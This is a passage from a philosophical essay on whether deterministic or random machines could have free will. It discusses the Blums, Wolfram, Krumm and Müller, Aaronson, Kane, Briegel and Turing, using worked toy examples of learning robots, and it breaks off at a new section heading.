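In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Manuel and Lenore Blum reject Lloyd's claim that unpredictability produces the feeling of free will. They say the feeling comes from recognising that one has choices and must keep deliberating to select one. This is close to McCarthy's explanation, but the Blums connect it to a detailed design for a machine.

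The Blums' Conscious Turing Machine has many processors. At every tick of its clock, each processor submits a small piece of information, such as an idea, a question or an answer. The pieces compete, and the winner enters a tiny short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors. They call each winning piece a conscious thought. Their original design uses chance, but here they replace it with a seeded pseudorandom number generator, which makes the machine deterministic for its whole lifetime.

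When the machine plays chess, different processors produce different candidate moves. One broadcast may contain the question of which move to make, and later ones may contain questions about what would follow from each. Until the machine chooses a move, its broadcasts represent several moves as available. It has no access to most of the work inside its processors, so its decision may seem to come from nowhere. But it can correctly report that it considered alternatives and that the decision came from within itself.

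The Blums give three definitions:

| Term | Definition | Does the machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | The ability to violate physics | No |
| The feeling of free will | The broadcast thoughts that occur while it works out the consequences of its options | Yes |
| The exercise of free will | Choosing the option it believes has the greatest utility | Yes |

Under these definitions, the robot can "rightly" believe in its own free will while lacking it, because it correctly believes that it is choosing between options but has no power to violate physics. The Blums' definition of free will is so strict that people would lack it even in an indeterministic world, because quantum events also follow physical laws. Few philosophers on either side use the term this way. List points out that a judge who asks whether someone acted of her own free will doesn't require that she could break the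 laws of nature.

The machine also shows that being deterministic is different from being under someone else's control. The Blums count a decision as autonomous if the machine makes it based on what it knows, even if it knows that the alternative is pain or death. They would not count a decision as autonomous if an outside operator had installed a processor whose submissions always won the competition, though both machines could be deterministic.

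This machine exists only in theory. If someone built it, its broadcasts would show that it represented its options, but whether the machine felt anything when it did so would depend on whether the Blums' theory of consciousness is right.

### Computational irreducibility

The vending machine that sells a drink for two coins is easy to predict far into the future. To find out whether it will hold a coin after a million coins have gone in, we only need to know that a million is even. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argues that some systems allow no such shortcut, a property he calls *computational irreducibility*. The only way to find out what these systems will do is to work through the steps.

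Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. In one called Rule 30, each cell is 0 or 1. If a cell's left neighbour is 0, the cell becomes 1 when it or its right neighbour is 1. If the left neighbour is 1, the cell becomes 1 only when it and its right neighbour are both 0. Starting from a single 1, the first five rows are:

1

111

11001

1101111

110010001

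The middle digits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. They continue without any obvious pattern, although the rule is deterministic and fits in two sentences.

According to Krumm and Müller's *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), Wolfram suspected that the brain follows definite laws but that its overall behaviour is computationally irreducible, and that this is why the will appears to be free. He didn't define irreducibility exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed, roughly, that a function f is irreducible if every efficient way to compute f(n) also has to compute f(1) through f(n − 1). Krumm and Müller say it is unclear how many functions meet this definition.

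The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will may appear free without being free. The same objection applies to Lloyd, whose account also explains why decisions are hard to foresee. Rule 30 also suggests that irreducibility is a poor test of freedom, because a row of digits doesn't choose anything.

### A cook and a computer in a safe

Krumm and Müller accept Bringsjord's objection and try to describe something closer to actual freedom. They imagine a world with deterministic physics and an emotional cook, John, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One evening, scientists scan his flat, including his brain and body, and start a perfect simulation on a computer locked in a safe. The next morning, John thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The computer gives the same result.

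If the simulation finishes before breakfast, the scientists can show John that they predicted his choice. If it finishes afterwards, they can still open the safe and show him that his state the previous evening was enough to produce that choice. Krumm and Müller argue that John must have free will in both cases or in neither. If they are right, the speed of the prediction, on which Lloyd's second result depends, is irrelevant to whether he has free will.

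Instead, they think it matters whether the computer had to represent John's thoughts about his wife. If it could predict the omelette without representing those thoughts, John would have reason to worry that they played no essential part in his choice. But if every successful method has to include a counterpart of them, he can still regard them as the source of his choice. On this view, John is the pattern of thoughts rather than the particular matter in his flat, so the computer in the safe contains another representation of him.

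They call this *computational sourcehood*. A process has it if reproducing its outputs typically requires simulating it almost exactly, step by step, including everything that matters to how it works. They conjecture that a wide variety of processes have it, and that a universal Turing machine, which can reproduce the outputs of any other Turing machine, will usually have to do so by simulating that machine step by step.

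They show that a standard textbook universal machine works in this way. At regular points in its run, anyone who knows its coding scheme can read off the complete state of the machine it is simulating. To extend this to all universal machines, Krumm and Müller need to define what counts as containing a simulation, and they run into three problems:

- A wasteful machine might calculate an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise it and stop at once. The conjecture therefore cannot cover every process.
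- If the decoding method can be any computation, it can do all the work itself. Krumm and Müller prove that a machine that only counts steps would then qualify as simulating every other machine. This remains true even if the decoding has to be fast.
- A universal machine could encrypt most of the memory it is simulating. It would still be going through the steps, but no simple decoding method could find them. Their argument for this is informal.

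Their last version requires decoding to preserve structure, so that similar states of the simulated process correspond to similar states of the computer. They have no rigorous definition of "similar" and leave the conjecture unproved.

A proof of the conjecture would help answer Wyard's objection that a computer's behaviour is traceable to outside causes. If nobody could derive the output from those causes without going through the computer's own process, that process would be more than an incidental stage. But an incompatibilist who requires an ultimate source would still say that the starting state came from somewhere else. The conjecture also covers Turing machines in general, many of which have no beliefs or goals, so computational sourcehood could be at most part of free will.

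### Copying a program and copying a brain

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, thinks there may be an important difference between programs and people. He focuses on what he calls *Knightian freedom*, physical unpredictability that nobody can describe with probabilities. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risks with known probabilities. A robot that based its choices on radioactive decay would be unpredictable, but it would not have Knightian freedom, because physicists can calculate the probabilities of decay.

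A digital program doesn't have Knightian freedom either. Engineers can copy its entire state, run the copy ahead on a faster computer and see what it does with a given input. They can also rewind it, as in the test of the delivery robot's stated reason. They can therefore predict what the program will do without understanding how it works, but they need its inputs, which may be unpredictable.

Aaronson answers arguments like Lloyd's with the example of a sealed envelope. Lloyd's contrary decider makes the prediction wrong by finding out what it is and doing the opposite. If the predictor puts the prediction in an envelope that stays closed until after the decision, the decider can't do this. This doesn't refute Lloyd's theorem, because the contrary decider can run the predictor's program itself. But a delivery robot has no access to the faster computer in the engineers' office, so the theorem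 doesn't rule out the engineers predicting what the robot will do.

A brain may be harder to copy. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* explains this with a particle whose spin has several possible directions. Measuring the spin forces it into one of them and destroys the other possibilities, and trying to copy the original state does the same.

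Aaronson suggests that some quantum states left over from the early universe might have Knightian uncertainty, and calls them *freebits*. As Science News describes the proposal, a freebit could slightly alter a brain cell's signals, and chaotic brain activity could then amplify the change until it affected a decision. Freebits would have to be quantum states because a machine could in principle copy ordinary information without disturbing it.

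Nobody has shown that decisions depend on such states. Even if some do, predicting most of a person's decisions might not require a perfect copy of her brain. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* notes that a computer could do it if the mind is mostly classical. Lloyd cites Max Tegmark's calculation that quantum coherence cannot survive on a large scale in the brain. That is a bigger problem for theories on which the brain computes with quantum states than for Aaronson's, which only needs ordinary processes to amplify a small quantum disturbance.

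### Whether copying removes freedom

Even if Aaronson is right that programs can be copied and brains cannot, it is unclear why this would make people freer. Suppose an engineer secretly copies the delivery robot's state one night and runs the copy. The next morning, the original compares the corridors and takes corridor B, just as the copy did. The robot would have gone through the same process if the engineer had never made the copy. If it would have been free in that case, it is hard to see how the copy could change that.

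Whether the robot has free will does not seem to depend on whether its program can be copied. Suppose we put the program in tamper-proof memory that erases itself whenever anyone tries to read it. Nobody could then copy the robot, but it would compare corridors exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that it would have gained free will. Aaronson could answer that this is only an engineering obstacle, whereas the laws of physics might prevent anyone from copying a brain. That would protect the brain more securely, but it would not explain why being impossible to copy makes something free. His proposal doesn't have to settle this, because he regards other, more metaphysical aspects of free will as possibly outside science.

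Copying does threaten freedom in a more practical way. Someone who holds a copy of an agent can test sales pitches on it, resetting it after each failure. If each of a thousand different pitches independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 99.3%. The copy's owner can then use only a successful pitch on the original. The original may still respond to reasons, but someone else has chosen which reasons it hears. The agent loses some protection from manipulation, just as it would if its opponent had no copy but could predict it very well.

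### Predictable choices

List's objection applies to all attempts to base free will on unpredictability. He doesn't like alcohol, so he always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants, and his friends can predict that he will. He still thinks that the choice is up to him and that he could order something else. People are often predictable because they choose for reasons that others understand, and on List's view this doesn't suggest that they lack free will.

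His example also creates a difficulty for Lloyd's fourth question, because List can predict his own order. If the question is about this decision alone, List would answer yes, and Lloyd would have to call him a liar. Lloyd could say that the question is about decisions in general, but then a person could pass the test because of a few difficult decisions, even though she foresees most of what she does.

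Unpredictability isn't always desirable. Hospital staff would not think their delivery robot had become freer if it began leaving blood samples in random places, and patients would prefer a surgeon who predictably refuses to operate drunk. In such cases we value the agent's behaviour depending on good reasons, which usually makes it easier to predict.

An incompatibilist can accept everything List says about the restaurant. List's friends predict his order from his preferences, and they would be wrong if he decided one evening to try the wine. A prediction from a program's complete state and input cannot fail in this way unless the hardware fails. The incompatibilist is troubled because the state and input allow only one output, which is equally true of a program that nobody can predict.

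## Whether randomness would give a machine free will

When two corridors are equally good, the delivery robot uses its step counter to choose between them. Suppose engineers replace the counter with a source of quantum random bits inside the robot, and that quantum events really do happen by chance. If we count the source as part of the robot and not as an input, the same state and input can now lead the robot into either corridor. Premise 2 then no longer applies, and the argument from a fixed program gives no reason to deny that the robot has free will. But this doesn't show that it does, and it is hard to see what the robot has gained from the random source.

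### Two runs that differ in one bit

On the first run, the random bit is 0 and the robot takes corridor A. The engineers restore its earlier state and give it the same input. This time the bit is 1 and the robot takes corridor B. It had the same program, beliefs and goal both times, so nothing about the robot explains why it took A the first time and B the second. According to the *luck objection*, the difference is therefore a matter of chance, and the robot did not control it.

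The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* illustrates the luck objection with a person who decides to steal. If there was a chance until the last moment that she would decide otherwise, there is a possible world exactly like ours up to that moment in which she does. Nothing about her before the decision accounts for the difference, so according to the objection, the difference is luck and she cannot be responsible for her decision. Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* gives the example of Maddy, who leaves her comfortable couch to get a beer although she almost chose not to. The objection is that whether she gets up is beyond her control, because her mental states do not determine it.

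Van Inwagen's version is called the *replay argument*. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. If the moment were replayed 100 times, she might tell the truth in 70 replays and lie in 30. Van Inwagen thinks her actual decision would then look like one result of a chance process, such as a coin toss.

The random bit does no harm when the corridors are equally good. If corridor B is faster and the robot is carrying an urgent blood sample, a bit that sometimes sends it into corridor A makes it worse at its job. The bit would give the robot an alternative it lacked before, but only by letting it act against its best reason.

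Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, reply that an undetermined action can still have an explanation. The robot took corridor A because it wanted to reach the laboratory and corridor A leads there. Nobody can give a *contrastive* explanation of why it took A instead of B, but they think that anyone who demands one has simply stipulated that indeterminism rules out agency. They are right that the action has an explanation, but the luck objection is also about control. Although the robot's goal controlled where it was going, nothing in the robot controlled which corridor it took.

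### The slave of a random program

People hesitate to attribute free will to an artificial agent because a program determines its next step. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2018), the physicist Hans Briegel argues that randomising the program changes little. Instead of being the slave of a deterministic program, the agent becomes "the slave of a random program", a phrase he credits to Sandu Popescu. Randomness can make some computations more efficient, but Briegel doesn't see how it would make the agent free.

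He still thinks that randomness can contribute to freedom if it occurs in the right kind of process. Several philosophers agree that where it occurs matters. McCall and Lowe, for example, answer the replay argument in *Indeterminist Free Will* by specifying more precisely where in decision-making the indeterminism occurs.

### Chance proposes and evaluation selects

*Two-stage models* put chance early in deliberation. In the first stage, chance affects which options or considerations come to mind. In the second, which can be deterministic, the agent evaluates them and chooses. Dennett sketched such a view in 1978, and Alfred Mele and Laura Ekstrom later developed it in detail.

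Suppose the robot has four possible routes, which its program would score at 9, 7, 4 and 2. A random source proposes two of them, and the robot takes the one with the higher score. There are six equally likely pairs:

| Best route in the pair | Number of pairs | Probability that the robot takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Score 9 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Score 7 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Score 4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Score 2 | 0 | 0 |

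The robot's behaviour is undetermined, but it never takes the worst route, and it always has a reason for its choice between the two routes it considered. Because those two are picked at random, it sometimes misses the best route, which a robot that scored all four would always take. Random proposals are more useful when there are too many options to examine, as when someone is looking for a proof or planning a novel.

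Mele's version requires chance only in whether certain beliefs come to mind, which the agent would not control even in a deterministic world. He argues that she therefore loses no significant control over her decision. She also gains what he calls *ultimate control*, which means that there is no time before the decision when conditions entirely outside her are sufficient to produce it.

The robot with the internal random source has ultimate control in this sense, because its programmers' work and its camera's input are not enough to determine which route it chooses. Its choice therefore can't be fully traced to outside sources, although Wyard says a computer's behaviour always can. But if the engineers moved the random source into a separate box and sent the same bits through a cable, the robot would lose its ultimate control, even though it would consider the same routes and choose between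 them in the same way. This kind of sourcehood therefore seems to depend too much on whether the random source is inside the robot's casing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty. Once the random source has generated two routes, the program determines which one the robot takes. The robot had no choice about which routes came up, or about the fact that it would take the better one if they did. By the transfer rule in van Inwagen's consequence argument, it had no choice about its route. Defenders of two-stage models apparently have to reject this reasoning. But incompatibilists often rely on it to show that determinism rules out free will, and without it they need another reason to require chance. Ekstrom has since criticised her earlier account and now puts the indeterminism in the decision itself.

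### Kane's self-forming actions

Robert Kane also puts the indeterminism in the decision, but he requires it only in some decisions. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he describes a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but also to go on for the sake of her career. Kane thinks she is trying to make both choices at once, and that each effort interferes with the other. In his account, this conflict produces indeterminism in her brain, so neither effort is certain to succeed.

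Whichever choice the businesswoman makes, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do for her own reasons. Kane compares this with a man who brings his arm down on a glass table to break it. Even if it is a matter of chance whether the glass breaks, he is responsible if it does, because he was trying to break it. The businesswoman is making two such efforts, so she is responsible whichever one succeeds.

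Kane calls choices like hers *self-forming actions* because they help form her character. If she stops to help now, she may become someone who would never walk past an assault. Her later actions could then follow from her character without any indeterminism and still be free, because her earlier choices helped form it.

People who are torn between two options may be doing something like trying to do both, even if it may seem irrational to try to do two things that cannot both happen. The luck objection is harder to answer. If we replayed the scene, the businesswoman would help in some replays and go on in others, and nothing about her beforehand would explain the difference. The glass table example shows that a person can still be responsible for doing what he was trying to do when chance affected whether he succeeded. But the man wanted only one result, so his case does not show that the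 businesswoman controls which of her two efforts succeeds.

### Whether a machine could meet Kane's conditions

The robot might be carrying an urgent blood sample when its camera shows a visitor who has fallen. One process in the robot builds up support for stopping to call a nurse, and another builds up support for continuing to the laboratory. Each inhibits the other, both contain quantum noise, and the first to reach a threshold takes control of the wheels. Engineers could also make the noise increase when the two processes are almost equally strong, so that the indeterminism results from the conflict, as Kane requires.

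This robot would have the structure that Kane describes, but he also requires the agent to will both outcomes. Two processes that compete for the same wheels might just be two programs, each with its own goal. For the robot to be torn, it would have to care about both the sample and the visitor. More noise would not make it care, since that depends on whether the robot has real desires and whether they belong to the robot as a whole.

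The choice would also have to shape the robot's later motives. A learning robot could give more weight to whichever process won, so that stopping for one visitor made it more likely to stop for the next. Its engineers would still supply its first motives, but a person's first motives also come from outside her.

### A robot that learns to guard a door

Briegel proposes placing the randomness in an agent's memory. A simple animal such as a roundworm responds directly to what is happening to it. An animal that can recall something without acting on it is less tied to the present, but if it only repeats what it remembers, its past still determines what it does. Briegel thinks random variation in how it recalls and combines its memories can make it less tied to its past.

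He and Gemma De las Cuevas had already designed an artificial agent that works this way. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2013) describes the agent's memory as a network of *clips*, short fragments of remembered experience. A perception activates one clip, which activates another with a certain probability, and so on. The agent acts when this random walk reaches a clip that triggers an action. Briegel and De las Cuevas call the process *projective simulation* because the agent runs through possible experiences before it acts.

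Their main example is a robot that defends a row of doors. An attacker shows an arrow, disappears, and comes back one door to the left or right. The robot has to move to the correct door, but at first it doesn't know what the arrows mean. The smallest version of its memory has four clips, two for the arrows and two for the robot's moves:

- "left arrow" leads to "move left" or "move right"
- "right arrow" leads to "move left" or "move right"

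Each connection has a weight, which starts at 1. The probability that the walk takes a connection is its weight divided by the total weight of the connections that leave the same clip. Both moves therefore start with a probability of 1/2. When a move is correct, the robot receives a reward and adds 1 to the weight of the connection it used. After one reward for moving left when it sees the left arrow, the probability of that move is 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2/3.

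| Rewards for moving left after the left arrow | Weight of "move left" | Weight of "move right" | Probability of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9/10 |

In this simple version, wrong moves leave the weights unchanged. Briegel and De las Cuevas also let the weights drift back towards 1, as a kind of forgetting. The more a robot forgets, the fewer attackers it blocks in the long run, but the faster it adapts if the attacker swaps the meanings of the arrows.

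The robot can also check a move before making it. For each connection, it stores a tag that records whether the move earned a reward last time. If the walk reaches a move without a good tag, the robot goes back to the arrow and tries again, up to a set limit. Suppose it has had one reward for moving left and may make two attempts. It finds the correct move on the first attempt with probability 2/3. If it fails, the second attempt has the same chance, so the total probability is 2/3 + (1/3 × 2/3) = 8/9. Without the check, the same memory would produce the correct move with probability 2/3.

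### New episodes from old ones

Larger networks allow longer walks. If the robot has learned what red arrows mean and then sees a blue one, the clip for the blue arrow can activate the clip for the red arrow, which already has a strong connection to the correct move. The robot can also create clips for things that have never happened. If one perception often leads it to move either up or right, the memory can merge the two moves into a new clip, and the robot could then try moving diagonally. If that move earns a reward, the connections that led to it become stronger.

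Briegel thinks that his agent does more than follow a random program. Random changes to an ordinary logic circuit could make its output meaningless, but in projective simulation, chance produces variations on behaviour that has already worked, and the agent can explore them in memory before it acts. He calls this "self-generated choice". He claims only to show how a physical system could have a primitive kind of freedom, not to explain conscious choice or the nature of human freedom.

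Useful variation does differ from useless variation. An agent that recombines its memories can find solutions that nobody programmed, using weights learned from its own experience to guide the search. But the luck objection still applies to this agent, because a random event determines whether the door robot moves left or right.

### A cat under a desk

Müller and Briegel answer the replay argument with a slightly larger network. A cat sits on the floor beside a sunny desk where her owner is typing. She first remembers the warmth of the sun on the desk. She then jumps with probability 1/2, or else remembers that her owner once gave her attention when she disturbed him. From there she again jumps with probability 1/2, or else remembers that he brushed her off the desk. After that memory, she walks away with probability 1/2, or else returns to the memory of the warm desk.

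In each round, the cat jumps with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, walks away with probability 1/8, and starts again with probability 1/8. Since a new round has the same probabilities, the chance that she eventually jumps is 3/4 ÷ (3/4 + 1/8) = 6/7, and the chance that she walks away is 1/7.

Judged only by the result, the cat is like a lottery that produces a jump six times out of seven, but Müller and Briegel point out that each run also contains a series of memories that makes sense of what she does. When she walks away, it is because she has just remembered being brushed off the desk. At any moment she either jumps or goes on deliberating, and she walks away only after she has thought of a reason to. A coin with the same odds would give her no such reasons and nothing to learn from afterwards.

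This is a good answer to the claim that undetermined behaviour must be arbitrary. It doesn't fully remove the luck, because we can start the replay later, when the cat is remembering her owner's attention. In half the replays she jumps, and in the other half she goes on to remember being brushed away. Müller and Briegel accept that nothing explains why she does one rather than the other. They also limit their claim to what they call *free agency*, a capacity that cats and crows have, and leave open whether moral responsibility raises further problems.

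### Whether a pseudorandom generator would do as well

The door robot could use a pseudorandom generator instead of a quantum source. The toy generator with seed 3 gives the draws 0.72, 0.21 and 0.50. Suppose the robot sees a left arrow three times and moves left whenever the draw is below the current probability of that move:

| Draw | Probability of moving left | Move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
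| 0.72 | 1/2 | Right | No reward |
| 0.21 | 1/2 | Left | Reward |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | Left | Reward |

The probability of moving left is now 3/4. The robot has learned just as it would have from quantum bits with the same values, although its state and input determined every move. A good pseudorandom generator would normally serve it as well as a quantum source, except against an opponent who discovers the seed and can predict where the robot will go. Müller and Briegel mention cockroaches, which escape predators by running in unpredictable directions, but a pseudorandom cockroach would be equally safe from a predator that couldn't work out its generator. They also point out that a pseudorandom version could not easily be extended into a quantum one, which may deliberate faster, but that is only an advantage in speed.

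Briegel agrees that the origin of the noise usually makes no practical difference, but he thinks it matters in principle because only quantum randomness is irreducible and can provide "genuine spontaneity". Müller and Briegel leave open whether a pseudorandom version would be a free agent, but they doubt that any deterministic model could be.

If the pseudorandom robot is as free as the quantum one, physical indeterminism adds nothing to the quantum robot's freedom. Both robots' freedom would depend on their ability to recall experiences without acting on them, vary them and learn from the results, which a deterministic program can do. Projective simulation would then support a compatibilist view of machines, although someone would still have to show that these abilities are enough for free will.

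Anyone who thinks only the quantum robot is free has to explain what the quantum source adds. Suppose the engineers replace the generator with a quantum source overnight. The next day the robot has the same memories and weights, and it learns in the same way. It can now do more than one thing in the same state, but it has no more influence over which one it does. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* raises a similar problem for Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who defend libertarian free will against the luck objection. The paper accepts that many of their arguments are useful, but denies that these arguments show indeterminism makes agents more responsible than they would be under determinism.

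An incompatibilist can answer that indeterminism only removes an obstacle to free will, and that the agent's memory and reasoning provide the control. This position is consistent, and it explains why randomness could be necessary for free will without being enough for it. But the door robot learns equally well with either source, so the incompatibilist needs another reason to think determinism is an obstacle, such as the consequence argument.

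On this position, as on Steward's view of action, much depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic interpretation, the earlier positions of particles determine each result of the quantum source, although nobody can know those positions exactly. If Bohmian mechanics is true, the engineers have replaced one deterministic generator with another whose seed they cannot read.

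## Why a learning system still follows one fixed rule

The door robot with the pseudorandom generator learned to block attackers, although its state and input determined every move. According to Premise 3, learning changes a system's parameters only by an update rule that itself stays fixed. If so, a machine like this does not escape its program, though many people feel that it does because it ends up doing things that nobody wrote into it.

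### Lovelace's remark and Turing's paradox

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. On her account, people have to supply the procedure but don't need to know the results beforehand. She explained that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations, and that it could switch to a different process when a specified condition arose.

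Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's objection did not rule out a machine that learns. Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her time could learn. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any discrete-state machine, including one that learns.

Alan Turing proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. In one version, the machine stores propositions and marks some of them as well established. It is built to carry out automatically any command it has marked this way. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so. It combines this with another stored proposition, that everything the teacher says is true, marks the command as well established, and starts its homework. Education can add any number of commands,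 including commands about how to reason, and the machine can produce some of its own by generalising from experience. But no lesson changes the built-in rule that the machine carries out well-established commands.

Turing held that the rules describing how a machine will react, whatever happens to it, do not change when it learns. Learning changes other rules, which are less sweeping and have "only an ephemeral validity". He saw that without this distinction the idea of a learning machine might seem paradoxical. He suggested a comparison with the United States Constitution, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the Constitution still governs how it does so.

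Turing also expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what was going on inside it. Lovelace's remark is therefore only partly true of such a machine. People supplied the procedure by which it learns, but they may have little idea what they have ordered it to do.

### Counting the parameters as part of the state

Turing's answer can be proved in a few lines. Let p be a learner's parameters, m everything else it stores, and x its input, including any rewards or correct answers that it receives. Three functions describe the learner:

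output = g(m, p, x)

next m = h(m, p, x)

next p = u(m, p, x)

The last function, u, is the update rule. If we leave p out of the state, the learner seems to violate system determinism, because the same m and x can give one output on Monday and another on Friday. A description of the vending machine that omits the held coin has the same fault. So let the state s be the pair (m, p). Then:

next s = f(s, x) = (h(m, p, x), u(m, p, x))

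Since h and u each give exactly one value and stay the same at every step, f does too. The learner is therefore a machine with one function of state and input, and nothing it learns can alter that function.

The assumption that u stays the same holds even for training programs that make smaller changes to the parameters as training goes on. Such a program calculates the size of each change from the number of steps it has completed, so that number belongs in the state. If engineers interrupt the training and adjust the size by hand, their adjustment is an input.

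### A learner with one weight

The smallest useful example has a single parameter, the weight w. When the learner receives a number x, it responds with wx. A teacher then gives it the correct answer y, and it changes its weight:

new w = w + 0.5(y − wx)x

The difference y − wx is the error. When x is 1, the rule moves w halfway from its present value to y.

Suppose the delivery robot receives x = 1 whenever it sees a "wet floor" sign. It turns left if its response is positive and right if its response is negative. Engineers make two copies with w = 0 and give each three lessons with the sign. They teach one copy that the correct response is 1 and the other that it is −1.

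| Lessons so far | Weight of the copy taught y = 1 | Weight of the copy taught y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

The copies now turn in opposite directions at the same sign, although their programs are identical. A single copy can also reverse its response without any change to its update rule. If the first copy has three more lessons, this time with y = −1, its weight goes from 0.875 to −0.0625, then to −0.53125 and −0.765625, and it turns the other way at the sign.

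If the engineers reset the weight to 0 and repeat the six lessons, they get the same six numbers every time. If they give the three negative lessons first, the weight ends at +0.765625, so the order of the lessons can determine which way the robot turns. The robot's behavior depends heavily on its past, but only through a starting weight and a list of inputs.

Briegel mentions that, in the most general case, the input to an agent's program may be its entire history of perceptions. A machine that remembers its lessons and looks up its response in a fixed table could therefore replace the learner. If x is always 1 and y is either 1 or −1, the table needs 2,097,151 entries to cover every possible history of up to 20 lessons. For the first 20 lessons, this machine behaves exactly like the learner, which stores only one number. McCarthy might care about this difference, but premise 2 applies to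 both machines in the same way.

### Rules that rewrite themselves

A learner can also change its update rule. Suppose we replace the 0.5 in the formula with a stored number, r, which starts at 0.5. After each lesson, the program adds 0.1 to r if the error has the same sign as the previous one, and halves r if the signs differ. The first lesson does not change r because there is no previous error. If the teacher always gives y = 1, the weight is 0.75 and r is 0.6 after two lessons. The third lesson therefore moves the weight to 0.90 instead of 0.875.

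Experience has changed the rule for w, so premise 3 is false if it refers to that rule. But the state now contains w, r and the sign of the last error, and the rule for all three together is still fixed.

Someone could make the rule for r learnable as well, and then the rule for changing that rule. A program can even rewrite itself completely, because computers normally keep instructions in the same memory as other data. For example:

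1. Add 5 to the total.
2. Add 1 to the number in instruction 1.
3. Go back to instruction 1.

The total goes from 0 to 5, 11 and 18, because instruction 1 becomes "add 6" and then "add 7". Turing gives a household example of an instruction that leads to its own removal. A mother puts up a notice telling Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning to see if her shoes are ready, and to destroy the notice when he comes home with them.

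While a program rewrites itself, the processor keeps following the same rule. It reads the instruction at the current address, carries it out, and goes on to the next. The idea goes back to *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), which describes a universal machine with one unchanging table of rules. The machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and imitates it. If it overwrites the description, it starts to imitate a different machine but still follows the same table. For a self-modifying program, the state is the whole memory, including the instructions, and f is the rule that the processor applies to it.

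The comparison with the Constitution works up to a point, because people can amend the Constitution, including its article on amendments. But people can also ignore or overthrow their constitution, and a computer cannot ignore or overthrow f. Turing's distinction between "rules of conduct" and "laws of behaviour", from another part of his paper, helps to explain why. Rules of conduct are precepts, such as stopping at red lights, that a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as that he will squeak if you pinch him. The function f resembles a law of behaviour. It describes everything the machine does, including any rewriting of its own precepts, and the machine need not contain any representation of f.

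A robot that ordered a new processor and had a technician install it would be a harder case, because the old f might no longer describe it. One could look for a function that describes the robot and the workshop together, but that system would include the technician, who, unlike the robot, was not designed to be deterministic. A program that learns or rewrites itself on ordinary hardware does not raise this problem.

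Premise 3 should therefore refer to the function that updates the whole state, not the rule that updates the weights. That version is true, but it follows from premise 1, because any system whose state and input always determine its next state has such a function. So the case against free will still depends on premise 2.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

The proof shows that a learner has a *fixed law*, meaning that the function f never changes. People who call a machine's rule fixed may instead mean that the machine has a *fixed objective*, which somebody else chose and it cannot change. Or they may mean that it has a *closed space*, so that its design determines everything it could ever represent or do.

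The one-weight learner has all three limitations, which makes them easy to confuse. Its objective is to reduce the error. If we measure the error by ½(y − wx)², its slope with respect to w is −(y − wx)x, so the update rule moves w downhill by half the slope. A teacher can train the learner to turn either way, but cannot train it to stop fitting the teacher's answers.

The learner's space is closed because its response is always a multiple of x. Its response to −1 must therefore be the negative of its response to 1. If a teacher alternates between the two inputs and gives 1 as the correct answer to both, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5, −0.25, 0.375 and −0.3125, and eventually swings between about 1/3 and −1/3, however long the training continues. Briegel's agent has a much larger space, but he says that its rules for combining memories determine what is conceivable for it.

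A system that follows a fixed law can still change its objective. Suppose the delivery robot stores how much weight to give speed and quiet, and a fixed law adjusts those weights when patients complain. One could argue that the robot has a deeper objective, to avoid complaints, which never changes. But a robot that just copied the objective of whichever robot it met last would have no deeper objective guiding it. A system can also have a fixed objective without being deterministic. For example, a robot with a quantum random source can still be learning to maximise a reward that its makers chose.

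Brains may also follow a fixed law. If the laws of physics do not change, they cover everything that happens when a person learns, including the changes in the connections between her neurons. If the laws are indeterministic, they give probabilities for what happens next, but they can still stay the same. Turing thought we cannot easily convince ourselves that people have no complete laws of behaviour, since no amount of searching would entitle us to say there were none. An unchanging law therefore does not distinguish computers from people. At most, they differ in that the computer's law allows only one next state, and the comparison with people whose decisions are nearly deterministic applies here too.

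Different versions of the argument against free will need different meanings:

| Complaint about the learning machine | Meaning of "fixed" that it needs |
|---|---|
| It could not have done anything else in that state with that input | A fixed law that allows only one result |
| It only pursues what its makers told it to pursue | A fixed objective |
| It can never do anything really new | A closed space |

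The numbered argument depends only on the law being fixed. It can seem to establish more because "a fixed rule" also suggests a machine that cannot revise its goals and can do only a few things. A machine could have a fixed law without either limitation. The section on trained systems discusses the complaint about goals.

### An engine block and a coconut

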